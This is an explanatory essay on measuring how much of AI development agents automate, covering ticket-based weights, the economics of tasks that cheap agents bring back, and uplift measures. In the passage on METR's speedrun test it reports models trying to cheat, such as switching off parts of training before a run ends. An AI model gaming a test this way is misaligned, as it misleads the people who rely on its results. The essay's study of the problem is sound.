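# Weighting AI development work by past tickets when cheap agents change which tasks get done

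## What past tickets record and why they are used as weights

AI development is the work of designing, training, testing and running AI systems. The companies that do it now hand a good part of it to agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing code, running it and correcting what fails. How large that part could become matters to forecasters, regulators and the companies themselves, because AI that does most of the work of building AI might speed up the whole field. A common way to estimate it is to collect tasks that engineers finished in the past, check which of them an agent can do, and weight each task by the hours a person spent on it. But engineers chose those tasks when every one of them took a person's time, and agents change how much of a person's time a task takes.

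### What the work consists of

*When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides the work of building a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) into engineering and research. Engineering includes writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training, while research includes deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out which ideas to try next.

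OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the steps behind a single improvement. Researchers design it, write evaluations (tests of how well a model performs), build the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behavior during training, and, if it works, merge it into a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up all the others.

The number of possible experiments is almost unlimited, as ablations show. An ablation removes or changes one part of a model or training method to see what that part contributes. Suppose a team makes three changes to its training method at once and the model improves. To learn which change helped, the team can train the model three more times, leaving out one change each time. Another three runs would test each change on its own. A busy team may well stop before that, since somebody has to set up each run, find the compute for it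 and read the results.

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, gives a much finer list of more than sixty tasks. It is modeled on O\*NET, a database that breaks down about 1,000 jobs in the US economy into tasks. Epoch AI's tasks fall into six categories, and OpenAI, which sorted its own researchers' use of agents by the same list, labels them decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. "Run", for instance, includes watching a training run and getting it back on course when something goes wrong. Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it from end to end with little or no human involvement. These ratings don't determine how much each task should count toward a total, which requires some record of what people at a company spend their time on.

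### From ticket to test item

Many software teams already record their work in tickets. A ticket is an entry in a team's tracking system for one piece of work, such as a bug to fix, a feature to add or an experiment to run. It usually includes a description, the name of whoever took on the work, the dates it opened and closed, and a link to the code that resolved it. Some teams also log the hours spent or estimate them beforehand. On public code-hosting sites, tickets are usually called "issues".

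Tickets record some kinds of work better than others. In Anthropic's examples of what its employees take on as they gain experience, a junior engineer fixes a broken export button, a more experienced one investigates why the network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. The button fix is well suited to a ticket, but the decision about next quarter probably happens in a meeting and may leave no ticket except the ones it causes other people to open.

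A closed ticket is useful for testing agents because it contains both a request and an answer that the team accepted. The tester restores the codebase to its state just before the fix, gives it to the agent with the text of the ticket, and runs automatic tests on the result. SWE-bench, a standard benchmark of this type, pairs open-source codebases with real bug reports.

*BenchMeUp* (2026) presents a system for building software benchmarks from written specifications. For one kind of item, the system starts from a pull request (a proposed code change that colleagues review before it enters the codebase) that closed an issue and added or changed a test. It accepts the item only if that test fails on the code before the pull request and passes on the code after it. If the test already passed on the old code, an agent could succeed by doing nothing, and if it still failed after the accepted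 fix, a correct answer would be marked wrong.

Tasks invented for an evaluation tend to reflect what their makers happened to think of. Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) described early evaluations as piecemeal, built from tasks that intuitively seemed relevant. In a later essay, Epoch AI recommended picking actual work tasks that people do regularly and repeatedly checking how well AI does them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) suggests, as one measure of AI's contribution to research, the fraction of software engineering tasks in a company's own codebase that a model can solve. According to a footnote, this fraction is hard to define precisely because someone has to decide how to count and weight the tasks, and how much human review is too much for the work to count as autonomous.

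Even a large, honestly collected sample of tickets needs weighting. A rule like the one in *BenchMeUp* admits only tickets that come with a test, so the resulting suite will contain many bug fixes and hardly any design work. An agent's pass rate on that suite is then a poor guide to the share of the team's work it could do. The usual fix is to measure success separately for each kind of task and weight each kind by its share of the team's week.

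### The weighted score

A weight is a number that fixes how much one task, or one kind of task, counts in a total. If $w_i$ is the weight of task $i$ and $s_i$ is the agent's success rate on it, from 0 to 1, then the weighted score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weighted average is the sum of each success rate times its weight, divided by the sum of the weights. The weights normally come from a team's work mix, which is the share of its work that each kind of task makes up over a period. Historical weights come from the work mix of a past period, usually as shares of recorded engineer hours.

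In an invented example, a team records 100 engineer hours in a week, and trials on old tickets show that agents can do all of the new code and tests but none of the other work.

| Kind of work | Hours (weight) | Agents' success rate | Weight × success |
|---|---|---|---|
| New code | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Debugging | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Design and decisions | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Tests | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | | 50 |

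The historical score is 50 divided by 100, or 50%. If a later agent could also handle half of the debugging, the score would rise to 65%.

Hours serve as weights partly because they put very different tasks on one scale. A one-line fix and a three-week rewrite each close one ticket, but few people would want them to count the same. Hours are also convenient, since companies pay for them and many teams already log or estimate them. Researchers also use human time as a rough measure of how hard a task is. OpenAI, for example, sorts its researchers' tasks into difficulty groups by the time a person would need for them.

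There is an economic argument too. A team that divides its time well keeps moving hours toward whichever kind of work gives more for the next hour, until no further move helps. The hours it ends up with then carry some information about how much each kind of work matters to it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, uses time shares in this way in a model of research output:

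$$Y = q_n^{\beta}\, q_o^{1-\beta}$$

Here $Y$ is research output, $q_n$ is the quantity of code, $q_o$ is the quantity of everything else, and $\beta$ is the share of time that goes to coding. Economists call this form Cobb-Douglas, the simplest standard formula for output that needs more than one input.

Suppose that the amount of code and the amount of other work each grow in proportion to the hours spent on them, $h_n$ for code and $h_o$ for the rest. One more hour of coding then adds about $\beta Y/h_n$ to output, and one more hour of anything else adds about $(1-\beta)Y/h_o$. A team that wants the most output from a fixed week will make these equal, which requires spending a fraction $\beta$ of its time on code, so $\beta$ can be read off the team's timesheet. The exponent also means that 1% more code raises output by about $\beta$%. If the invented team divides its time well and something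 like this formula describes its output, then 1% more new code raises its output by about 0.4%, because new code takes 40 of its 100 hours.

This is a decent argument, but it has two limits. It leaves out compute, so a training run that one engineer launches in an hour has a weight of one hour however many chips it uses. It also covers only the value of doing slightly more or less of each kind of work at the costs the team faced at the time, so it doesn't show what the team would do if one kind of work became fifty times cheaper.

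Similar weighted scores have already been published. In its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic calculated the share of each occupation that Claude can perform, weighting the tasks it covers by success rate and by each task's importance in the job. For AI development, Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic put the share of its research and development that Claude "leads" at 26% in August 2026, based on internal records such as Slack messages. "Leads" is level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, at which AI does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Different ways of counting such a share can give different results.

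### The work nobody did

The invented week lists only work that was worth a person's time. The same team might also have wanted six more ablations and a small dashboard for comparing training runs, about 30 hours of work in all, but dropped them because nobody had the time. Whether these tasks are still open tickets or were never written down, the timesheet shows no hours for them, so they have zero weight and add nothing to the formula's numerator or denominator. An agent that could do all 30 hours of this work and an agent that could do none of it would both score 50%.

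That would be harmless if the work stayed undone. But with an agent, an ablation that used to take an afternoon may need only a few minutes of a person's attention, so the team has little reason to skip it. In a survey by Anthropic (2025), the company's staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise.

People who used to do the 50 hours of new code and tests that agents have taken over now have that time for other work. Some of it will go to debugging and design, which agents in the example cannot do, and some to work that hardly existed before. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that people may shift toward verifying that experiments were properly designed and run. Old tasks can also disappear. Epoch AI's example is the memo that summarizes key takeaways, which AI systems may not need if they have other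 ways to communicate with each other.

Historical weights supply a fixed list of tasks, which is needed to tell whether this year's agent is better than last year's. A comment on a Redwood Research blog post called the fraction of work done by AI a "relatively useless" measure because it ignores the fact that having AI changes what work a company does. That seems too strong, given this use. The objection applies when people take the 50% as a forecast of how much of the team's work agents will do next year, because next year's work won't be the same 100 hours.

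The mix of work changes in response to agents. The question is how much a score weighted by past tickets overstates or understates the share of work agents do after that change, and which weights would be more accurate.

### Automated share and uplift

How much work AI automates is a separate question from how much it speeds up progress. The automated share is the weighted fraction of work that AI does, and uplift is the factor by which AI raises productivity. In the invented week, if agents did the new code and the tests without taking any human time, people would need 50 hours for the old list instead of 100, an uplift of 2 on that list. If people spent 15 hours on instructions and review, they would need 65 hours, and the uplift would be about 1.5. The automated share is 50% in both cases. Uplift also depends on which tasks are used to measure it, as METR (2026) pointed out in a post on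 task substitution, because people reallocate their time once AI is available.

Old tickets can be used to measure either uplift or the fraction of work an agent could do alone, which makes the two easier to confuse. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR had developers choose issues from their own open-source projects, then randomly allowed AI on some and forbade it on the rest. Comparing how long the two groups of issues took gives an estimate of uplift, but it doesn't show what fraction of the work an agent could have done alone.

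Making employees more productive would probably speed up AI progress by a smaller factor. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, considers a case where AI helps a company as much as if all its employees did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research guesses that AI research and development would then go only about 2.15 times as fast, because experiments also need compute, which has not grown. AI progress as a whole would go about 1.75 times as fast, because part of it comes from larger training runs rather than better methods. These estimates use a Cobb-Douglas-type formula with an exponent of 0.55 for labor. Redwood Research considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would make research and development go between 1.5 and 2.6 times as fast.

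## Why tasks were skipped and which ones cheap agents bring back

The team that dropped six ablations and a dashboard probably did so because somebody guessed, without calculating, that the results wouldn't be worth the time. Writing that guess down in dollars lets us work out which of these tasks will come back once an agent can do them.

### The decision rule

Let $v$ be what a finished task is worth to the team, and let $h$ be its human cost, which covers the engineers' time and any compute the task needs. Before agents, the team did the task if $v \ge h$. Agents add a second way to get it done, at agent cost $a$. A team that picks the cheaper way does the task if

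$$v \ge \min(h, a)$$

Everything that anybody wanted done then falls into one of three groups:

- Kept tasks have $v \ge h$. The team did them by hand and still does them, though it may now give them to an agent.
- Returned tasks have $a \le v < h$. They weren't worth a person's time, but they are worth what an agent costs.
- Tasks that are still skipped have a value below both costs.

In the hours logged before agents, a returned task looks the same as one that no agent will ever make worthwhile.

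A skipped task stays skipped until the cost of doing it with an agent falls below its value. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) give a personal example in *Formal Uplift*, a note on the model behind METR's uplift measures. One of them had done almost no programming for his own use. Earlier coding tools made it easier to build an app, but he began only when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request.

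In the six invented examples below, an engineer's time costs $150 an hour, the rate that METR (2026) used to compare what people and agents spend on the same research problem.

| Task | Value | Human cost | Agent cost | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for a stable module | $2,000 | 40 hours = $6,000 | $700 | Returned |
| Dashboard | $500 | 8 hours = $1,200 | $170 | Returned |
| Small ablation | $1,500 | 12 hours + $200 compute = $2,000 | $380 | Returned |
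| Large ablation | $50,000 | More than $200,000 (compute) | More than $200,000 (compute) | Still skipped |
| Refactor | $10,000 | 100 hours = $15,000 | $12,500 | Still skipped |
| Bug fix | $3,000 | 6 hours = $900 | $200 | Kept |

The module is stable, so tests would catch few new bugs in it, and a sensible team would not have spent 40 hours writing them. At $700, they are worth writing. The dashboard and the small ablation also become worth doing at the agent's price. The refactor, which reorganizes code without changing what it does, is now cheaper but still costs $2,500 more than it is worth. For the large ablation, compute alone costs four times the value of the result. The bug fix was always worth doing, so giving it to an agent saves the team $700 but doesn't increase the amount of work that gets done.

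Before agents, the log would have shown six hours for this whole list, all on the bug fix. The four tasks that are now worthwhile would have taken people 66 hours.

### What goes into agent cost

Agent cost has five parts. Inference is the cost of running the model itself, and compute is the cost of whatever the agent runs on other machines, such as a training experiment. The other three parts are people's time, which goes into specifying the task, reviewing the result and maintaining it afterwards. The costs in the table might split up like this:

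| Task | Inference | Compute | People's time | Agent cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | $100 | – | 4 hours = $600 | $700 |
| Dashboard | $20 | – | 1 hour = $150 | $170 |
| Small ablation | $30 | $200 | 1 hour = $150 | $380 |
| Refactor | $500 | – | 80 hours = $12,000 | $12,500 |
| Bug fix | $50 | – | 1 hour = $150 | $200 |

Small inference costs add up. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, described an OpenAI chart on which the median researcher's AI spending rose from near $0 a day in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August, the cost of four hours of a person's time at $150 an hour. He guesses that the steep rise from late July began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the cost of running the best agents grows faster than the length of the tasks they can do, which would make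 them less competitive with people over time.

The compute for experiments can cost much more than the agent's inference. When METR had agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, experiments made up around 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its setup was wasteful, since the agents had continuous access to four servers of H100 chips and ran many experiments, so experiments would probably make up a smaller share of a careful team's costs.

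The speedrun results also suggest that agents have their biggest advantage on small jobs. METR estimated that people need about $2,500 of labor for each 1% of speedup. It then looked for the budget above which an agent no longer does better than people would with the same money. For the six models it tested, that budget was between $0 and about $3,000. Earlier benchmarks had shown the same pattern, with agents ahead at low budgets and behind at high ones. If this holds more widely, the tasks that cheap agents bring back will mostly be small. But The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the test left out models released soon afterwards, such as Fable 5 and Opus 5, so the limit may well be higher by now.

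Explaining a task to an agent takes a person's time, which sets a minimum cost for using one. In Anthropic's interviews with its own staff, one person said they would probably not bother using Claude for a task that should take them less than ten minutes. Another described a "cold start problem", in which Claude lacks the engineer's knowledge of how the team's code works, so explaining the task can take longer than doing it. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) considers a minimum time for every task, such as 15 minutes, which costs $37.50 at $150 an hour. With that minimum, a task worth $30 that takes a person 20 minutes, or $50, to do by hand would still be skipped even if the agent's own work were free.

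Review is harder to estimate because it depends on how often the agent fails. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) gives the expected cost of delegating a task as

$$C_a + C_v + (1-p_a)\,\phi\,C_w$$

where $C_a$ is the cost of having the AI do it, $C_v$ is the cost of checking, $p_a$ is the chance that the AI gets it right, $\phi$ is the chance that the check catches an error, and $C_w$ is what it costs a worker to do the task by hand. If the check finds an error, the worker does the task over.

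This works for the bug fix. If the check catches every failure, delegating costs $200 plus $900 times the chance of failure, so the agent is worth trying first if it succeeds more than about 22% of the time. It doesn't work for a returned task. The team wouldn't spend $1,200 redoing a $500 dashboard by hand, so after a failed attempt it would drop the task or perhaps try the agent again. One attempt is then worthwhile if the chance of success times the value exceeds the agent cost, which for the dashboard requires a success rate of at least 34%. So agents can bring back a good deal of work that they don't do very reliably, if the check is cheap and catches the failures.

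The second condition can be hard to meet. In METR's speedrun test, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains vanished when METR reran their final versions. According to The Decoder, the models also tried several times to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the end of the run. A team that accepted such results would have paid for experiments that led it to false conclusions.

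According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), compute and accumulated knowledge lower the cost of automating a task, while slow feedback and a shortage of experts raise the cost of verifying it. Some tasks then become too expensive to check, even though checking them is technically possible. The refactor is a similar case, because most of its 80 hours go into reading changes to code that other code relies on. It would get done if people's time on it fell to 63 hours. AI can do some of the reviewing. When Anthropic studied past incidents on claude.ai, it found that an automated Claude review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them.

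The same paper argues that economic pressure pushes companies to deploy AI work without verifying it. A team that skipped the review would save most of the refactor's 80 hours, bringing its cost below $6,500, and would judge it well worth doing. Two teams with the same agents and the same wish list could therefore bring back quite different tasks if one insists on more checking than the other.

Maintenance comes later and is easy to leave out. Somebody has to repair the dashboard when the training log format changes and update the tests if the module turns out to be less stable than the team thought. Some Anthropic employees who used Claude spent more time on certain kinds of task than before, which they generally attributed to debugging and cleaning up Claude's code or to understanding code they hadn't written.

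### When the team's hours are fixed

So far we have assumed that the team can buy another hour of engineering for $150. In practice, a team can rarely hire a skilled engineer for an afternoon, and its hours are more or less fixed for weeks or months. Cunningham sketches this case as a person with a fixed amount of time choosing from a list of tasks, each with a payoff and a length.

If the tasks are small compared with the week, a good plan is to rank them by value per human hour and work down the list until the hours run out. The value per hour of the last task that fits is the bar for everything else. Call it $\lambda$. If a task needs $t$ hours of people's time and $m$ dollars of inference and compute, it clears the bar when

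$$\frac{v - m}{t} \ge \lambda$$

Suppose the bar is $400 an hour. A task worth $3,000 that takes ten hours brings in $300 an hour, so the team skips it, even though it is worth twice the $1,500 of salary it would use. A task missing from the log can therefore be quite valuable, since its absence is evidence only that the team had better uses for the time.

Agents help a task over the bar by reducing $t$:

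| Task | Value per human hour, by hand | Value per human hour, with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | $500 | $2,950 |
| Small ablation | $108 | $1,270 |
| Refactor | $100 | $119 |
| Dashboard | $63 | $480 |
| Tests | $50 | $475 |

With a bar of $400, the team used to do only the bug fix, and now it also does the tests, the dashboard and the small ablation. The refactor still falls well short of the bar. The large ablation isn't in the table because its compute costs more than its result is worth, however few hours it takes.

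The bar can also move. Giving the bug fix to an agent frees five hours, but supervising the three returned tasks takes six, so the team needs an extra hour. If agents make many tasks attractive at once, supervision time becomes scarcer and the bar rises. At $500 an hour, the team would skip the tests and the dashboard again. If agents instead take over much of the team's existing work and the wish list is short, the bar falls, and tasks that never looked worthwhile may get done, some of them by hand.

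### Tasks that cheap labor does not bring back

Agents replace people's time but leave a task's other costs unchanged. If those costs exceed the task's value, the task stays skipped however good the agent is. The large ablation would cost $200,000 in compute even if setting it up and reading the results took no effort.

Compute blocks some research in this way. METR says it may take millions of dollars of training compute to measure accurately how a new pretraining method (a method for the first and largest stage of training) performs on a frontier model. Some ideas can be tested more cheaply, for example with a trial on a much smaller model. An agent might well make the trial worth running, but the trial is a different task from the full experiment and usually less informative.

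It isn't clear how much AI research is held back for reasons like this. In a note on AI that speeds up its own development, METR (2026) lists possible bottlenecks in data, training compute, inference compute and experiments, and does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

Calendar time can also rule a task out. Suppose the small ablation needs a week of training and the team will choose its method on Friday. An agent can start the run minutes after somebody has the idea, without waiting days for an engineer to set it up. But the training still takes a week, and the result will be much less useful after the team has decided.

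A shortage of reviewers is a less obvious obstacle, because reviewing is labor too. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) compares buying AI tools without adding review capacity to installing more machines at the start of a factory line without expanding inspection, which only moves the queue. A team-wide average can hide this shortage. The team's bar may be $400 an hour, but the one person who understands the training code may have so much valuable work waiting that her bar is $1,500. If the small ablation needs an hour of her time, it brings in only $1,270 for that hour, so it stays skipped.

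Many rejected requests were never worth much. *Deciphering WONTFIX* (Curtis, Kasiviswanathan and Eisty, 2025) examined a random sample of 400 from 44,376 issues labeled "wontfix" in popular GitHub projects. In 25% the discussion never got going, 15% concerned one user's own setup, 14% had a workaround, 10% belonged to another project and 8% were duplicates. Another 11% were infeasible, too difficult or more complex than their value justified, and this is the only category in which the cost of labor clearly matters. An older study of 667 such issues in mostly C# projects, *Won't We Fix this Issue?* (2019), found that developers gave lack of time as the reason for 1.0% and called 4.9% impossible or too expensive to fix. Nearly half were requests for features that already existed or that nobody needed.

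These figures don't show what fraction of skipped tasks would return. "Wontfix" marks a refusal, and a team that wants something but has no time for it will more likely leave the ticket open or never write one. The figures are still a good reason not to run agents on an entire old backlog and count every success as returned work, since some successes, such as closing a duplicate request, would do nothing that anyone needed.

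Ablations are a better place to look for work that people wanted but skipped. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) searched the reviews of about 22,800 submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, and found 5,960 papers for which a reviewer had suggested a specific missing ablation. In 41 of the 50 papers it checked, the researchers accepted the suggestion and added the experiment, in their reply or in a later version. So they could have run these experiments with human labor. The request probably made the experiments more valuable, since acceptance at the conference might now depend on the results. This suggests that many skipped ablations are fairly close to being worth doing, and a modest fall in cost might have the same effect as a reviewer's request.

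### Cases that are hard to sort

Some of those authors may not have thought of the missing ablation, in which case it was on no wish list and, strictly speaking, nobody skipped it. The practical solution is to ask whether the team would have turned the idea down as too expensive if somebody had suggested it before agents. If so, the task belongs with the returned work. People also spend little effort thinking up experiments they could never afford to run, so cheaper execution probably leads to more ideas. Agents can contribute ideas too, though they added few in the one test at hand. Abramovich and Chechik had GPT-5.4 propose ablations for papers whose experiments it couldn't see. Of 105 proposals, 58 matched ablations reported in the papers, and 7 were valuable ones that the papers didn't contain.

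Tests that agents bring back raise a different problem, because much of their value comes from saving time on other work. If they save ten hours of later debugging, those hours are worth $1,500 at the salary rate of $150 an hour, but $4,000 to a team that only takes on work worth at least $400 an hour. If agents soon learn to do the debugging as well, the tests will save fewer human hours and be worth less.

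Tests can also bring back other tasks. Suppose they catch enough mistakes to cut the human time on the refactor from 80 hours to 60. Its agent cost drops from $12,500 to $9,500, which is below its value of $10,000, so the refactor comes back too. A team that evaluated the refactor separately would wrongly predict that it stays skipped, so some tasks have to be considered together.

METR also notes that economics offers no standard way of dividing work into tasks, and the division can change which work counts as skipped. The tests for the stable module take 40 hours and are worth $2,000 in total. But perhaps three of those hours would cover the one function that everybody worries about and provide half the value. Those three hours cost $450 and are worth $1,000, so a sensible team would have written those tests by hand long ago and skipped only the other 37 hours of work.

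Finally, people don't always follow the rule. Some Anthropic employees said that Claude lowers the "activation energy" of starting a task and helps them stop procrastinating. This implies that some of the work now getting done was always worth its human cost, and nobody did it because it was dull. By the rule, this work belongs with the kept tasks, though it looks like returned work in the records. People also start tasks that they should skip under the rule. METR points out that people divide their time according to how much they believe AI speeds them up, which may differ from how much it really does. For example, a team that underestimates the review a refactor needs will start it expecting a cost of $5,000 and find out along the way that it costs $12,500.

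## What returned work is worth

Agents brought back three of the six tasks on the invented list: the tests for the stable module, the dashboard and the small ablation. Together these took 60 human-equivalent hours, the time a person would have needed to do them. At $150 an hour, that is $9,000 of labor. The results are worth only $4,000 to the team, which is why it had chosen not to pay for that labor before.

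| Task | Human-equivalent hours | Labor at $150 an hour | Value | Agent cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 40 | $6,000 | $2,000 | $700 | $1,300 |
| Dashboard | 8 | $1,200 | $500 | $170 | $330 |
| Small ablation | 12 | $1,800 | $1,500 | $380 | $1,120 |
| Total | 60 | $9,000 | $4,000 | $1,250 | $2,750 |

The team is $2,750 better off, which is less than a third of the labor figure. A team that follows the decision rule skips a task only if its value $v$ is below its human cost $h$, so the gain from getting any skipped task back, $v - a$, is smaller than the apparent saving, $h - a$. The apparent saving is the real one only for kept tasks, such as the bug fix.

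Nobody writes $v$ down. If we know only that the team refused these three tasks at $9,200 (the labor plus $200 of compute) and accepted them at $1,250, the gain could be anywhere from nothing to $7,950. Knowing whether the team accepted a price in between narrows this range. Suppose last year's agent could have written the tests for $3,000 and the team turned that down. The tests must then be worth less than $3,000, so the gain from them is at most $2,300, compared with a limit of $5,300 based on the human cost alone.

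### Three measures of uplift

Cunningham and Whitfill work out the same problem for everything a person does in a period, counting in hours instead of dollars. The person has $T$ hours and chooses to do $x_j$ tasks of each kind $j$, which take $t_j$ hours each. The choice maximizes some objective $u(x)$, such as profit or the number of papers finished. AI lowers the hours per task from $t^0$ to $t^1$, and the person's best choice changes from $x^0$, the old tasks, to $x^1$, the new tasks. The new tasks are whatever the person chooses to do once AI is available, so some may not involve AI.

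Uplift on old tasks is the factor by which AI shortens the old list:

$$U_{\text{old}} = \frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^0_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^0_j}$$

Uplift on new tasks compares the same two sets of time costs on the new list:

$$U_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^1_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^1_j}$$

Uplift in value is the factor by which the person's results improve:

$$U_{\text{value}} = \frac{u(x^1)}{u(x^0)}$$

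This last ratio makes sense only if the objective comes in natural units, as profit does. If $u$ just ranks outcomes from worse to better, we can instead define uplift in value as the fewest hours needed to reach a given level of results without AI, divided by the fewest hours needed to reach it with AI. Cunningham and Whitfill prove that both definitions give the same number if the objective scales in proportion, so that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much.

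METR illustrates the measures with a software engineer who writes four documents and four pull requests in an eight-hour day, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

The old list used to take eight hours and now takes six, so uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or +33%. The new list would have taken twelve hours without AI and takes eight with it, so uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or +50%. To calculate uplift in value, METR supposes that the day's value is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests. That value rose from $\sqrt{4 \times 4} = 4$ to $\sqrt{4 \times 8} \approx 5.66$, an increase of 41%.

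It is no accident that the value figure falls in the middle. If people choose their tasks well and the objective scales in proportion, then

$$U_{\text{old}} \le U_{\text{value}} \le U_{\text{new}}$$

The left half holds because the engineer could have kept the old mix of work. With AI, the old list takes six hours, so in eight hours the engineer could write a third more of everything, about 5.33 documents and 5.33 pull requests, for a value of 5.33. The engineer chose a different mix, which must be at least as good, so value has risen by at least a third. In general, a person with AI can do $U_{\text{old}}$ times as much of the old list in the same hours.

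The right half follows from the engineer's choice before AI. The new list would have taken twelve hours then, so the engineer could have done two-thirds of it in a day, for two-thirds of today's value. The engineer chose four documents and four pull requests instead, so the old day was worth at least two-thirds of the new one, and value has risen by at most half.

The two limits are close together here because AI only slightly changed how long tasks take relative to one another. In METR's second example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The third row below is an invented extension of that example in which the pull request takes 100 hours without AI.

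| Time for a pull request | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour to ½ hour | +33% | +41% | +50% |
| 5 hours to 1 hour | +67% | +124% | +200% |
| 100 hours to 1 hour | +98% | +900% | +4,950% |

In these examples, uplift on old tasks can't exceed +100%, because documents filled half of the old day and AI doesn't speed them up, while uplift on new tasks has no limit. In every row the engineer spends half the day on pull requests both before and after, so a timesheet would show no change in how the hours are divided.

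The value column depends on METR's square-root formula, which is an assumption about how well extra pull requests make up for missing documents. Without it, the task times and the two task lists give only upper and lower limits on the value. In the last row, those limits mean the engineer became between 2 and 50 times as productive, a range too wide to be much use.

### Demand curves and Cadillac tasks

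A demand curve shows how much of something people want at each price. Here, the hours a task takes stand in for price. Suppose a team would like to run six ablations this month, worth 14, 9, 6, 4, 3 and 2 hours, where an ablation's worth is the most hours of other work the team would give up to run it. By hand, each ablation takes 12 hours, so the team runs only the first. With an agent, each takes one hour of somebody's attention, so the team runs all six.

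The first ablation saves 11 hours that the team would really have spent. The other five each add their value minus the one hour they take, which comes to 8, 5, 3, 2 and 1 hours. The total gain is 30 hours. On a graph, this is the area under the demand curve between the old and new time per ablation. This is because, as that time falls in one-hour steps, each step saves one hour on every ablation the team runs at that point, which is one ablation as the time falls from 12 hours to 9, two as it falls from 9 to 6, and so on.

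The other two measures are rectangles whose height is the 11 hours saved per ablation. The old-task rectangle is as wide as the one ablation the team used to run, so its area is 11 hours. The new-task rectangle is six ablations wide, so its area is 66 hours. Cunningham and Whitfill show that the true area always lies between the two when an hour of other work is worth a constant amount, as it is in this example.

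Hulten's theorem, a common approximation in macroeconomics, comes closer by assuming that people do 1% more of a task when its cost falls by 1%. It multiplies the hours previously spent on a task by the logarithm of its speedup, which here gives $12 \times \ln 12$, or 29.8 hours. The estimate is close only because these six ablations happen to follow that pattern. If the team had run none by hand, the old hours would be zero and so would the estimated gain, as with the old-task rectangle.

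In that case the new-task rectangle errs badly the other way. Suppose thirty dashboards are each worth half an hour to the team. Each takes eight hours by hand, so the team builds none. An agent cuts that to 15 minutes, and the team builds all thirty. The gain is 7.5 hours, but the new-task rectangle shows 232.5. This overestimate has no upper limit, because the rectangle grows with the time a dashboard would take by hand, even though the team would never build one that way. If each dashboard took 80 hours by hand, the rectangle would be almost 2,400 hours and the gain would still be 7.5.

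METR calls such work "Cadillac tasks". The name comes from Cunningham's draft, where AI is more like a sale that brings a Cadillac, a luxury car, down to the price of a Toyota than a discount on every car. A buyer who always drove a Toyota may well take the Cadillac at that price, but hasn't gained the difference between the two old prices, because they were never willing to pay it.

Cunningham gives the example of spending five minutes a day having ChatGPT do a literature review that would have taken him eight hours. That is a speedup of about 100, and he would be doing 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day if he would otherwise have spent eight hours on the review, which he never planned to do. If he had always spent five minutes a day on such reading, the Cobb-Douglas formula would put his gain at about 5%. He guesses that language models mostly speed up work he wouldn't otherwise spend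 time on, and that his real gain is much lower than a doubling.

Cunningham and Whitfill suspect that Cadillac tasks are common, and suggest that they partly explain why workers report feeling two to ten times as productive while GDP growth remains modest. One way to check is to ask about value and speed separately. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median answers to three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. One of those questions was how long it would have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's, which is close to the definition of uplift in value that compares hours at a given level of results.

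The gap is in the direction the inequality implies, but METR had expected it to be larger. It was thinking of academics who use AI to make small websites that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Someone who spends about a tenth of the week on this has a speed uplift of at least $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 30 = 3.9$, however little the website matters. It is hard to put much weight on the exact numbers, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded and nobody can observe what they would have done without AI. But if a survey's only question is how much longer the finished work would have taken, it measures uplift on new tasks, and METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys have been reading the question that way.

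### Price indexes and the new-goods problem

Statistical offices have the same difficulty with inflation, because households buy different things when prices change. The oldest solution is to compare the cost of a fixed basket of goods in two periods. The Laspeyres index, from 1871, uses the basket people bought in the earlier period, and the Paasche index, from 1874, uses the basket from the later one. *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction* (Diewert and Shimizu, 2025) calls the two "equally plausible", though they generally give different answers.

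If we treat the hours a task takes as its price, AI lowers prices. Uplift on old tasks is then 1 divided by the Laspeyres index, and uplift on new tasks is 1 divided by the Paasche index. In METR's first example, the Laspeyres index is 6/8, or 0.75, so the old tasks take a quarter less time than before. The Paasche index is 8/12, or about 0.67.

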